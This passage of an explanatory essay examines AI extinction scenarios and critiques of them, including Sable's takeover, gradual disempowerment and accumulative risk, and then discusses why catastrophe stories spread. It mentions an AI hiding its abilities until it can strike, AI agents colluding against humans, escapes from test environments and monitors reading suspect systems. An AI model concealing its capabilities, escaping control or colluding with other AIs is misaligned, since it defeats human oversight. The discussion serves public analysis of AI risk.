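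Other critics think humans could win. Sable succeeds partly because its makers ignore warning signs and the laboratories have poor security, and Kraus suggests fixing both. Cheap AI programs could also read a suspect system's messages, and billions of other capable AI agents might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agents might side with one another and exclude humans. In the podcast that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun expected people to have AI assistants that block manipulative AI the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

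Collier mainly disputes the claim that humanity gets only one chance. That claim makes most sense if AI jumps so quickly from below human ability to far above it that researchers learn nothing useful from older systems. If AI improves steadily, people can make mistakes with weaker systems and correct them. Yudkowsky denies that the argument needs a sudden jump, but it is hard to see how he could be so certain without one. Still, steady progress would help only if people acted on warnings from weaker systems. The escapes from test environments in 2026 were such warnings, and many scientists thought the response was inadequate.

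In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the broader complaint that the book offers too little evidence for the claim in its title. They have a stake in this, since they work at an AI company whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world. Still, nobody can observe a superintelligence before one exists, which makes it as hard to show that one would be safe as to show that it would be dangerous.

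It is hard to be nearly certain of a conclusion that depends on many premises. If someone gives each of the six premises an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. To reach 90 percent, they would need to be more than 98 percent sure of each premise, on average. Someone can therefore reject MIRI's confidence and still think the risk is frighteningly high. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has criticised the book, makes a related distinction in the discussion of the online post *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies*. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares are not arguing for a 10 percent chance of ruin, and that he was not arguing against one.

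### Losing control without an attack

People might also lose control of the world gradually, with no AI trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for human labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even dictators need soldiers, who can refuse orders.

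If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, companies and countries that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that did not. As people lost their jobs, they would have less money to spend and could no longer threaten to strike. A government living on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

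At first, people might be richer than ever, perhaps living on payments from the state, while AI made most of the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI outcompetes people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. That could end in human extinction, even if every AI system did what its users asked.

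Kulveit and colleagues warn that trying to solve the problem by redistributing the wealth would make people dependent on the state just when the state needed them less. They suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, limiting its influence and strengthening human control of institutions, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The researchers' argument depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere, because workers who remained essential would keep some bargaining power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption in such scenarios, that technology keeps advancing while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead cause strikes, riots or wars that also interrupt AI development.

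In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hacked devices attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any of these problems alone, but together they leave it too weak to withstand a shock.

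This scenario is easier to imagine than microscopic factories because most of its ingredients already exist in milder forms. The hardest part to establish is that society could not recover from the collapse. Explaining how a society became fragile and fell does not establish whether survivors could rebuild it.

### Point by point

| | Restart story | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk |
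|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's motive | Usually to rule people | Its own goal, without malice | None needed | None needed |
| Speed | Sudden | Possibly months | Gradual | Slow damage, then a sudden collapse |
| Who survives | A few people | Nobody | Possibly most people, without power | Possibly some, who cannot rebuild |
| What ends the danger | A solar flare or a war | Nothing | Nothing, once people lose control | The AI may collapse along with society |
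| What people can do | Remember the cause | Ban superintelligence | Keep human influence over institutions | Tackle smaller harms before they combine |

Someone who knew only the restart story would watch for a machine that wanted slaves. Kasirzadeh retells an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, similar to the paperclip one, in which a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. The slower scenarios may not involve a single machine that people could watch. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

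The proposed remedies differ just as much. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. According to Collier, they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, a limit far below the tens of thousands used to train a leading model. Collier reports that more mainstream safety organisations think such policies are unworkable and would wreck the world economy. A ban might do little about gradual disempowerment, which requires only AI that is cheaper and better than people at most jobs, not superintelligence.

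### Why a ruling AI leaves no restart

MonkeyUser's survivors can start again because the sun has disabled the machine. If the machine were still running, anyone it had missed would face the same danger as before. They might be in more danger once they began to rebuild, because they could eventually make a rival AI.

A superintelligence might also wipe people out by accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) presents the "Human Fragility Argument". People can live only within a narrow range of conditions, including temperature and breathable air, and most possible future states of the Earth fall outside it. A system that could transform the planet, and that nobody could stop, would therefore probably make it unliveable unless someone had taken care to prevent this. People could not survive the loss of the atmosphere by hiding, as some might survive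 an attack by robots.

Collier lists several reasons an AI might spare some people, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject. For example, humans could be useful, good to trade with or pleasant to keep as pets. If one of those reasons held, humanity would avoid extinction, but people living as pets would not be starting a new civilisation.

An AI takeover could lead to a restart if the AI was dangerous but incompetent. Computers need electricity, spare parts and chip factories, all of which currently depend on human workers. An AI that killed most people before it could replace their labour might soon break down. MIRI expects a superintelligence to avoid this mistake by hiding its abilities until it could strike decisively. A less capable system might make the mistake, and that is probably the most plausible version of MonkeyUser's plot.

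Disasters that people cause with AI are more likely to leave survivors. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. A state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself may intend the killing, or nobody may intend it. "All or almost all" covers both extinction and an extreme collapse. Whether anyone could restart civilisation depends largely on what is still killing people afterwards.

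Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system built for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. They warn that people could use similar methods to design deadlier and more contagious diseases. An engineered pandemic could kill billions, but a disease cannot plan how to reach the people it missed. Remote islands might escape infection, and some people elsewhere might be immune. But in Sable's story, the plague is only an early step, and the AI that released it goes on to make the planet uninhabitable.

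An infrastructure failure could also leave survivors. If power grids, water supplies and food deliveries depended on AI and all stopped at once, cities could starve, as they might in Forster's *The Machine Stops*. Farmers and people who already lived without those systems would have a better chance of surviving, and no enemy would stop them from rebuilding.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether the collapse of civilisation would lead directly to extinction. Her scenarios ranged from losing half the world's population to losing 99.99 percent, which would leave about 800,000 people. She thought extinction unlikely even in the worst case. Survivors would be scattered, so a local famine or war would not kill them all, and they could live on stored food while they learned to produce their own. Her conclusion covers only survival, which is easier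 than rebuilding an industrial civilisation.

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which draws partly on Rodriguez's research, MacAskill is fairly optimistic about recovery. Survivors would inherit crops that early farmers spent thousands of years developing from wild plants. They would also have libraries, tools and already refined metal, and they would know that engines and antibiotics are possible. MacAskill points to Hiroshima, whose population returned to its pre-war level in little more than a decade after the atomic bomb. However, Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, while survivors of a global collapse would have no outside help.

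Fuel is one of the main reasons to doubt that survivors could rebuild. The Industrial Revolution ran on coal that people could reach with simple tools, and much of that is gone. Survivors might manage with charcoal, water power and the coal that remains near the surface, but industry could take much longer to return. MacAskill therefore sees leaving coal in the ground as a kind of insurance, as well as a benefit to the climate. A ruined climate, or a disease that kept coming back, would make recovery harder still. The policy researcher Haydn Belfield also connects these questions in a 2023 chapter, *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*.

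All these judgements rest on arguments and partial comparisons, because no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. They make it reasonable to guess that a few people would survive some disasters and begin again. They give less support to the idea that the survivors would forget the cause. The libraries they used to relearn steelmaking would also contain a great deal about AI, so survivors who recovered quickly would be unlikely to forget it completely.

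### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Philosophers such as Derek Parfit see an enormous difference between a few survivors and none. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the war that kills everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing.

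For their 2019 paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether other people agree. Their 2,507 participants came from samples of the British public, the American public and British students. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills 100 percent. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, or the one between 80 and 100 percent dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

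Only 23 percent of the British public did so when they read the plain version. Other participants read altered versions, and their answers suggest why the figure was so low:

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% |
| People become sterile and nobody is killed | 47% |
| A reminder that survivors would recover, while extinction is permanent | 50% |
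| Survivors would go on to build a far better world | 77% |

People seem to think mainly about the immediate deaths. When the catastrophe killed nobody directly, or when the researchers drew attention to the long-term future, many more people saw extinction as a separate kind of loss. Even in the plain version, people ranked extinction as the worst outcome and thought humanity should prevent it, so the low figure there doesn't mean they were indifferent to it.

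This may help explain the appeal of a story with survivors, though that is an inference, since Schubert and colleagues did not ask anyone to read or share a restart story. If most of the horror comes from the deaths, a storyteller can spare a handful of people, lose very little of it, and gain characters for the audience to follow. The same way of thinking could lead listeners to treat "nearly everyone dies" and "everyone dies" as much the same warning. A simpler explanation for the survivors is that a story without them is hard to continue.

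### "Science fiction" and the low bar

Critics often dismiss talk of extinction by AI as science fiction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this objection its own section, alongside "AI Is Just Software" and "AI Has No Body". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the objection more carefully. It calls the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a "daisy chain of thought experiments" and asks for extraordinary evidence to support an extraordinary claim.

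The warning resembles fiction, and Yudkowsky and Soares add to the resemblance by spending three chapters on a fictional AI called Sable. It also resembles religious stories of the end times. Neither resemblance settles whether the warning is true.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that many people who dismiss warnings about existential risk from AI put the burden of proof on the wrong side. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) responds mainly to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which called such warnings "fearmongering narratives" and urged readers to discuss the harms AI causes today. Price's principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors follow the same rule when they check many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing one could be fatal.

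Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

Price proposes commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude guide to the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people would still mean 800 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is at least a million times higher than that 1 in 10 million chance.

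Price considers two objections. The first is that the probabilities for AI are guesses by experts, with no long record behind them. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that people who must decide have to use the best judgements available. The second is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster, however unlikely, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price accepts that this would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but replies that the estimates for AI are far from tiny and come from leading scientists in the field.

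This answers the demand for extraordinary evidence quite well when the question is whether to investigate. People need strong evidence to believe that AI will kill everyone, but much less to investigate whether it could. Price takes no side on whether the catastrophe will happen. His principle would justify funding safety tests by people outside the companies and research into how AI systems acquire goals. It would not be enough to justify the worldwide ban that MIRI wants, because a ban has its own drawbacks and dangers, which would also have to be weighed.

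## Why catastrophe stories are remembered and retold

Most people who hear the book-length argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* get only a few sentences of it from a friend, a video or a headline. Whoever passes the argument on chooses what to include from the parts they remember.

An opinion piece in Fast Company Middle East, *Will AI wipe out humanity?*, claims that the story of annihilation by AI had "all the right ingredients to go viral". It offers no data, but psychologists have studied several likely ingredients in other stories. In *Corpses, Maggots, Poodles and Rats* (2014), Eriksson and Coultas divide the process of passing on a story into three steps. A person chooses whether to pay attention to the story, has to remember it, and then chooses whether to tell others. A feature that helps at one step may make no difference at another.

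### Paying attention and believing

When Eriksson and Coultas let people choose which urban legends to read based on their headlines, people tended to choose the more disgusting ones. Stubbersfield (2022) reviews this and related research in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, and finds that threatening images and bad news also attract attention. In one experiment, however, people were no keener to read legends about danger than legends about other people's relationships.

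The number of deaths a danger causes is a poor guide to how much it frightens people. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on a long list of qualities, most of which fell into two groups. The first, *dread*, describes risks that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and that people usually did not choose. The second, *unfamiliarity*, describes risks that are new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm and poorly understood even by scientists.

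Slovic summarised the results in the journal *Science* in 1987. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Unfamiliarity was less strongly linked to perceived risk. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely than the public's did. In one comparison, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Slovic also observed that a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause more alarm than a deadly train crash, because people take it as a sign of worse to come.

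An AI takeover has every feature of dread: nobody can stop the machine, nobody agreed to the risk, and everyone dies. It is also unfamiliar, since superintelligence does not exist yet and experts disagree about how it would behave. Like the small accidents Slovic described, the 2026 escapes from test environments alarmed people mainly as a sign of what more capable systems might do.

A chatbot that helps with emails is familiar, and people choose to use it. Someone could therefore dread superintelligence but feel relaxed about the AI on their phone. This may partly explain why most of Rethink Priorities' respondents agreed with the extinction statement but reported little daily worry, though the pollsters did not measure dread.

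People are also slightly more willing to believe claims about dangers than claims about benefits. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one stressing a danger and the other a benefit, much as one could say that 30 percent of people who try something get hurt or that 70 percent try it safely. On a seven-point scale of how true the statements seemed, 202 American volunteers gave the danger versions an average of 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. A second study with 977 volunteers found almost the same gap. This is one form of *negativity bias*, the tendency for bad things to influence people more than equally important good ones.

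Fessler and colleagues think evolution favoured this bias because ignoring a true warning could be fatal, while heeding a false one usually wastes only some time and effort. They compare the bias to a smoke alarm, which manufacturers make sensitive enough to go off over burnt toast so that it doesn't miss a fire. Price deliberately applies much the same reasoning in arguing that the risk from AI should be investigated.

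If people believe and repeat warnings more readily, traditional stories should contain more dangers than benefits. To test this, the researchers had students classify 220 popular urban legends. The students identified hazards about three times as often as benefits. In 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the ratio was about 1.5 to one. These collections cannot show whether belief, memory or the choice to retell caused the imbalance.

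People who mention a danger may also seem better informed. Boyer and Parren's *Threat-related information suggests competence* reports five studies in which participants judged which of two sources knew more. They tended to choose the source that mentioned a threat over the one that didn't. Someone who warns that AI will kill everyone might therefore sound more expert than an equally knowledgeable person who talks about its uses in medicine.

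### Remembering

People generally remember emotional material better than neutral material, and there is some evidence that they remember bad events better than good ones. They also remember information better when they have thought about its relevance to survival. In one series of experiments, participants imagined themselves in a foreign grassland and rated words by how relevant they were to staying alive there. They later recalled more of the words than people who had rated how pleasant the words were. But, as Stubbersfield reports, the advantage disappeared when other researchers used a more modern setting, so it may not extend to a threat from computers.

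Information about how people treat one another survives retelling even better than information about threats. A story about AI can include both. Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares' book, has a name, hides from its makers and steals from them. That gives readers a character to remember, which a technical explanation of how training produces the wrong goals would not.

A few impossible elements can also make a story easier to remember. Psychologists call an idea *counterintuitive* if it breaks a basic assumption about the kind of thing it describes, such as a ghost that walks through a wall or a statue that hears prayers. Norenzayan and colleagues gave people lists that mixed ordinary and counterintuitive ideas in various proportions. People remembered the lists best when a minority of the ideas were counterintuitive. The same researchers found that the most successful of the Grimm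 brothers' tales typically had two or three counterintuitive elements, though other researchers put the ideal number at one or two.

MonkeyUser's comic roughly fits this pattern. A thinking cloud of electricity rules humanity, but the stones are still heavy and a solar flare can still disable electronics. "Impossible" here means contrary to people's intuitions about minds and objects, whether or not engineers could build it. People who talk to chatbots every day may no longer find a thinking object strange, which would remove some of this advantage. Counterintuitive ideas are also rare in modern urban legends, and later experiments found that they help memory only when they make sense within the story. They probably add less to the appeal than danger or character does.

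Familiar plots affect memory too. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett published experiments in 1932 in which British participants retold a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts". In their versions, canoes became boats and the ghosts often disappeared. In later experiments, individuals sometimes remembered surprising details well, but after several retellings the stories moved towards what people expected. This suggests that someone retelling an unfamiliar AI scenario might turn it into a familiar one. For example, Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which no machine needs to rebel, but a listener who knows films about robot uprisings could easily remember a rebellion.

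### Choosing to pass it on

Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer ran experiments in which participants chose which pieces of information to pass on to the next person, without having to remember them. Participants preferred threats to positive, neutral and other negative information. According to the paper's abstract, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), the preference remained even when the researchers presented the threats as very unlikely. People choosing what to find out also preferred threats.

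Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* calls the result about unlikely threats particularly surprising, because one might expect people to share whatever is most useful. If the result holds for AI, telling people that the chance of extinction is only one in a thousand might not make them less willing to repeat the warning.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* (2018), which Boyer also co-wrote, found that Americans more often chose to pass on positive, calm stories. The audience seems to matter, because participants preferred to share negative stories only when sharing with friends. People may worry that strangers will think badly of them if they share only bad news.

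Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*, found that good conduct helped a story survive retelling more than excitement alone did. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments* describes a game in which players could tell their neighbours that they were safe or in danger. "Safe" signals spread faster than "danger" signals, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. Sending a signal during a game differs from telling a story, but the result is a good reason to doubt that alarming messages always spread faster than reassuring ones.

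The claim that the AI story has the right ingredients to go viral is only partly supported. Some of its features help people notice and remember it, but the evidence that they make people pass it on is mixed. Fast Company Middle East may have identified another ingredient in passing when it says the public loves the tale of Geoffrey Hinton, the "hero scientist" who left Google to help save humanity. That version centres on a person doing good, and a listener can admire Hinton without enjoying the thought of extinction.

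The piece also argues that two movements engineered the story: effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, and the rationalist community around Yudkowsky. Research on memory cannot settle whether they did, because a story can have these features whether or not somebody designed it.

### What happens over several retellings

In a *transmission chain*, participants retell a message from one to the next, as in the children's game of telephone. Researchers can then compare each retelling with the original.

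Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran 15 chains of about ten people each in Germany to discuss triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety was in dispute. The first person in each chain read six articles with differing views of triclosan and then discussed it face to face with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The discussions had no time limit.

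Most of the detail disappeared. In one chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. People in that chain added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains became less alike as they went on. Although all had started from the same articles, one ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and another on environmental damage.

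Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, about 24 percent of the original number of negative statements remained by the tenth position, compared with 11 percent of the positive ones. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to make the message more negative, while less worried people tended to do the opposite.

Listeners' opinions moved towards the tone of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues modelled this with a simple formula:

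new judgement = old judgement + *s* × (share of negative statements − old judgement)

Both judgements run from 0 (not dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and *s*, estimated at 0.45 from the experiment, measures how strongly the message influences the listener. Under this model, someone who started at 0.5 and heard a message that was 80 percent negative would move to about 0.64. They would then tell the next person a version that fitted their new opinion.

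In computer simulations, this feedback usually pushed a group further in the direction it already leaned. A balanced message became alarming in a worried group but reassuring in a relaxed one, so retelling does not necessarily make a subject more frightening. The participants in the real experiment were already fairly worried about chemicals, which may partly explain why their messages became more negative.

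A message can also become more negative because people reinterpret it. Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017), in *The sky is falling*, had 92 chains of four people retell a story with good, bad and ambiguous events. According to Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling*, the bad events survived more often than the good ones, and people increasingly interpreted the ambiguous events as bad. Reports of AI incidents contain many ambiguous events. "The model got out of its test environment" could mean someone left a security gap or the model was trying to escape, and a listener may remember only the second meaning.

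*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested whether dread makes the problem worse and whether repeating the facts corrects it. In the study, 154 people wrote messages in 14 chains. Half the chains were about nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and half were about food additives. The first person in each chain read articles with 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Each chain split in two at the sixth position, where one person received only the fifth person's message and another also received the original articles.

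Overall, 74 percent of the positive and negative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 percent for food additives. The nuclear messages became significantly more negative along the chain and the food messages did not, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends. Jagiello and Hills's conclusion that messages about dreaded subjects become negative faster is therefore less well supported than it sounds.

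Repeating the balanced articles made the messages more accurate. The sixth person in a chain distorted 20 percent of the statements when given the articles and 61 percent without them. Repeating the articles did not clearly make the messages less negative, since people could get their facts right and still choose mostly frightening ones. This comparison involved only seven chains on each subject, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. People who already knew more about the subject changed their opinions less, which suggests that explaining a risk before rumours spread may work better than correcting them afterwards.

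The press release for this study is an example of what the study examined. It included the claims that the research "explains why our world looks increasingly threatening" and that information becomes more resistant to correction as people share it (University of Warwick, 2018). Both claims are much broader than a result from 14 chains, in which the original articles did correct many factual errors.

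### A careful warning, retold

The following is an illustration, not an experiment. Suppose an AI researcher says:

> "Today's systems could not take over. If companies build systems far more capable than people, which may take decades, we could lose control of them. My guess is that there is a 5 percent chance of this causing human extinction. Better testing would lower that."

The experiments suggest what might happen to each part after several retellings.

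| Part of the warning | What might happen to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Today's systems could not take over | Disappears early | Moussaïd and colleagues found that reassuring statements disappeared faster |
| Companies may need decades to build such systems | Disappears | Messages became much shorter |
| We could lose control | Becomes "AI will take over" | Bebbington and colleagues found that ambiguous events became negative |
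| A 5 percent chance, which is a guess | Disappears | Blaine and Boyer found that people still passed on unlikely threats |
| Human extinction | Survives | It is both negative and threatening |
| Better testing would lower the risk | Disappears early | It is reassuring |

The last person in a chain of retellings might hear, "An AI expert says it's going to take over and wipe us out." This can happen without anyone lying, if each person shortens the message a little and keeps what seemed important.

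The table's predictions about hedges are its weakest, because none of these researchers tracked words such as "if" and "may" separately, and Moussaïd and colleagues found that side effects, personal anecdotes and other kinds of information disappeared at similar rates. The final version also depends on the group retelling the warning. A chain of AI enthusiasts might end with "Even the worriers think there's a 95 percent chance we'll be fine," which also loses the conditions and the advice about testing.

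### When people copy instead of retelling

None of the experiments above used a restart story or any other story about AI. Most required participants to pass something on, whereas people outside a laboratory can choose not to. The participants in Jagiello and Hills' study were mostly in their early twenties, and many of the other results come from small samples in a few countries.

Online, people can share a post without remembering, rewriting or even understanding it. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) compared retelling a story with sharing it online. He had 1,080 people in Britain retell short stories in chains of three, and asked another 1,200 whether they would share the same stories online. Each story had a neutral version and a version with one detail that made it negative, disgusting or threatening.

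Negative details helped stories survive retelling and made people more willing to share them. Threatening details helped stories survive retelling but did not increase willingness to share, and disgusting details had neither effect. People said they would share a story only 27 percent of the time when sharing was anonymous and 18 percent when it was with friends. These were stated intentions about stories of little personal interest, so real sharing could differ, especially once platforms promote popular posts.

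Copying a message preserves its wording, and very short messages are easier to copy whole. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is one sentence long, so people could quote all of it, but headlines still shortened it. DW's "Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'" kept the danger and the important people, but left out the request to make reducing the risk a global priority and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Readers had to open the article to find the rest. The same kind of loss can happen when someone cuts a short clip from a long interview or paraphrases a paper in a post.

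Even an exact copy can take on a new meaning. MonkeyUser's comic was a joke, but the anonymous page about ancient AI used it to illustrate a claim about real history.

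## How AI catastrophe stories travel online

A post about AI wiping out humanity spreads further when more people see each copy and more of them share it.

### A simple model of sharing

Suppose 1,000 people post the same video. The *reproduction number* (R) is the average number of further shares that one share produces. If R is 0.8, the 1,000 posts lead to 800 shares, which lead to another 640, then 512, and so on until the sharing dies out. A *cascade* is all the shares that descend from one original post. For S original posts, the cascades add up to

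S + SR + SR² + SR³ + … = S / (1 − R)

The formula works only if R is below 1. Above that, each round of sharing is bigger than the last, until the post runs out of new people to reach.

| R | Total posts from 1,000 originals |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5,000 |
| 0.90 | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 20,000 |

A small increase in R, the average number of new shares each share leads to, matters because it applies at every step. Raising R from 0.90 to 0.95, or about 6 percent, doubles the total number of shares. A more alarming title might be enough to cause an increase of that size in R.

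Large accounts matter because they start many chains of sharing at once. Suppose 300 people see each ordinary share and 0.3 percent of them pass it on, which gives an R of 0.9. If three million people see the same post on a celebrity's account and 0.3 percent share it, those 9,000 shares lead to a total of about 90,000. A story that spreads only moderately well between friends can therefore reach a huge audience if someone with a large following posts it.

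Epidemiologists use a similar R for infections. The economist Robert Shiller applied their models to stories in a 2017 lecture and a 2019 book, both called *Narrative Economics*. In his version, people who keep repeating a story are like infected people, and those who lose interest are like people who have recovered. A story spreads while it gains tellers faster than it loses them. Shiller counted the fear that machines will take people's jobs among the stories that keep coming back.

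One limit of the comparison with disease is that R changes as a post spreads. Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, found that people had less influence on the next person the further they were from the original post. If R started at 0.9 and fell by 0.1 at each step, 1,000 posts would lead to about 3,700 in all, compared with 10,000 if R stayed at 0.9.

Sharing a post is also a choice, unlike catching flu. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) likens sharing to gossip, which people do mainly for social reasons. On that view, someone who shares a post about the end of the world may not believe it, or may not have thought about whether it is true.

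Two cascades of the same size can also have very different shapes. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) distinguishes between broadcasts, where many people share a post directly from one account, and word of mouth, where the post passes along a chain. Researchers often have to guess which happened, because platforms don't reveal whom each person got the post from. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) shows that different guesses can make the same cascade look quite different.

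### What people click and what they share

Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) compared how true and false stories spread on Twitter, using about 126,000 retweet cascades from 2006 to 2017. Fact-checkers had assessed all of the stories. People were 70 percent more likely to retweet the false ones, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Replies to false stories expressed more fear, disgust and surprise.

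Large cascades tend to differ in shape from small ones, whatever they are about. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore compared cascades of true and false news of the same size, and the differences in shape largely disappeared. They concluded that both kinds of news spread in much the same way and differ mainly in "basic infectiousness", which in the model means that false news has a higher R.

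Neither paper shows that warnings about AI spread because they are false, since fact-checkers can't yet rate a prediction of extinction. They could rate some of the claims that accompany the warnings, such as what a particular AI system did in a test, but corrections may spread less than the claims themselves. In 60 million tweets about French politics, people shared each false story about 27 times on average and each correction about seven times, according to *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*. The researchers may have missed some corrections, and false stories were rare, with fewer than 5,000 shares in total.

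Negative words in headlines attract clicks, but the effect is small. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed experiments that the website Upworthy ran on its visitors between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy showed different people different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. The filtered data covered 12,448 experiments and about 2.8 million clicks. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent. The average click rate was 1.39 percent, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42 percent.

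Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words associated with fear would attract clicks, but headlines with more of them got slightly fewer. Sad words increased clicks, joyful words reduced them, and angry words made no clear difference. The experiments therefore give more support to the idea that bad news attracts clicks than to the idea that fear does.

Clicking is private, so people may share stories for different reasons than they click on them. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that negativity also makes people more likely to post links to news articles. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020), a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, found that anger was the emotion that helped false stories spread. But Acerbi's participants were no more willing to share a story when it contained a threat. These results suggest that a post blaming reckless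 companies might spread further than one that is merely frightening, though none of the researchers tested posts about AI.

Platforms also decide what people see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two Twitter feeds for each of 806 American users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm chose the posts in one feed by predicting what the user would reply to, share or linger over. The other feed showed the latest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated ten posts from each feed without knowing which was which.

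The posts that Twitter's algorithm selected in 2023 expressed more anger, by almost half a standard deviation, and more sadness and anxiety, by a little under a quarter of one. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose. This makes it harder to attribute the anger entirely to users' taste, because the comparison took account of whom they followed. Twitter has since become X, and the 2023 algorithm may be a poor guide to what X promoted in 2026.

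### From one source to the public

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed the *social amplification of risk framework* to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause an outcry while some serious ones attract little attention. In this framework, the process begins with a source, such as an accident or a scientist's warning. Reporters, campaigners, officials and other go-betweens decide what to pass on, and can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as new laws or lost trust in an industry, and news of those effects can start the process again.

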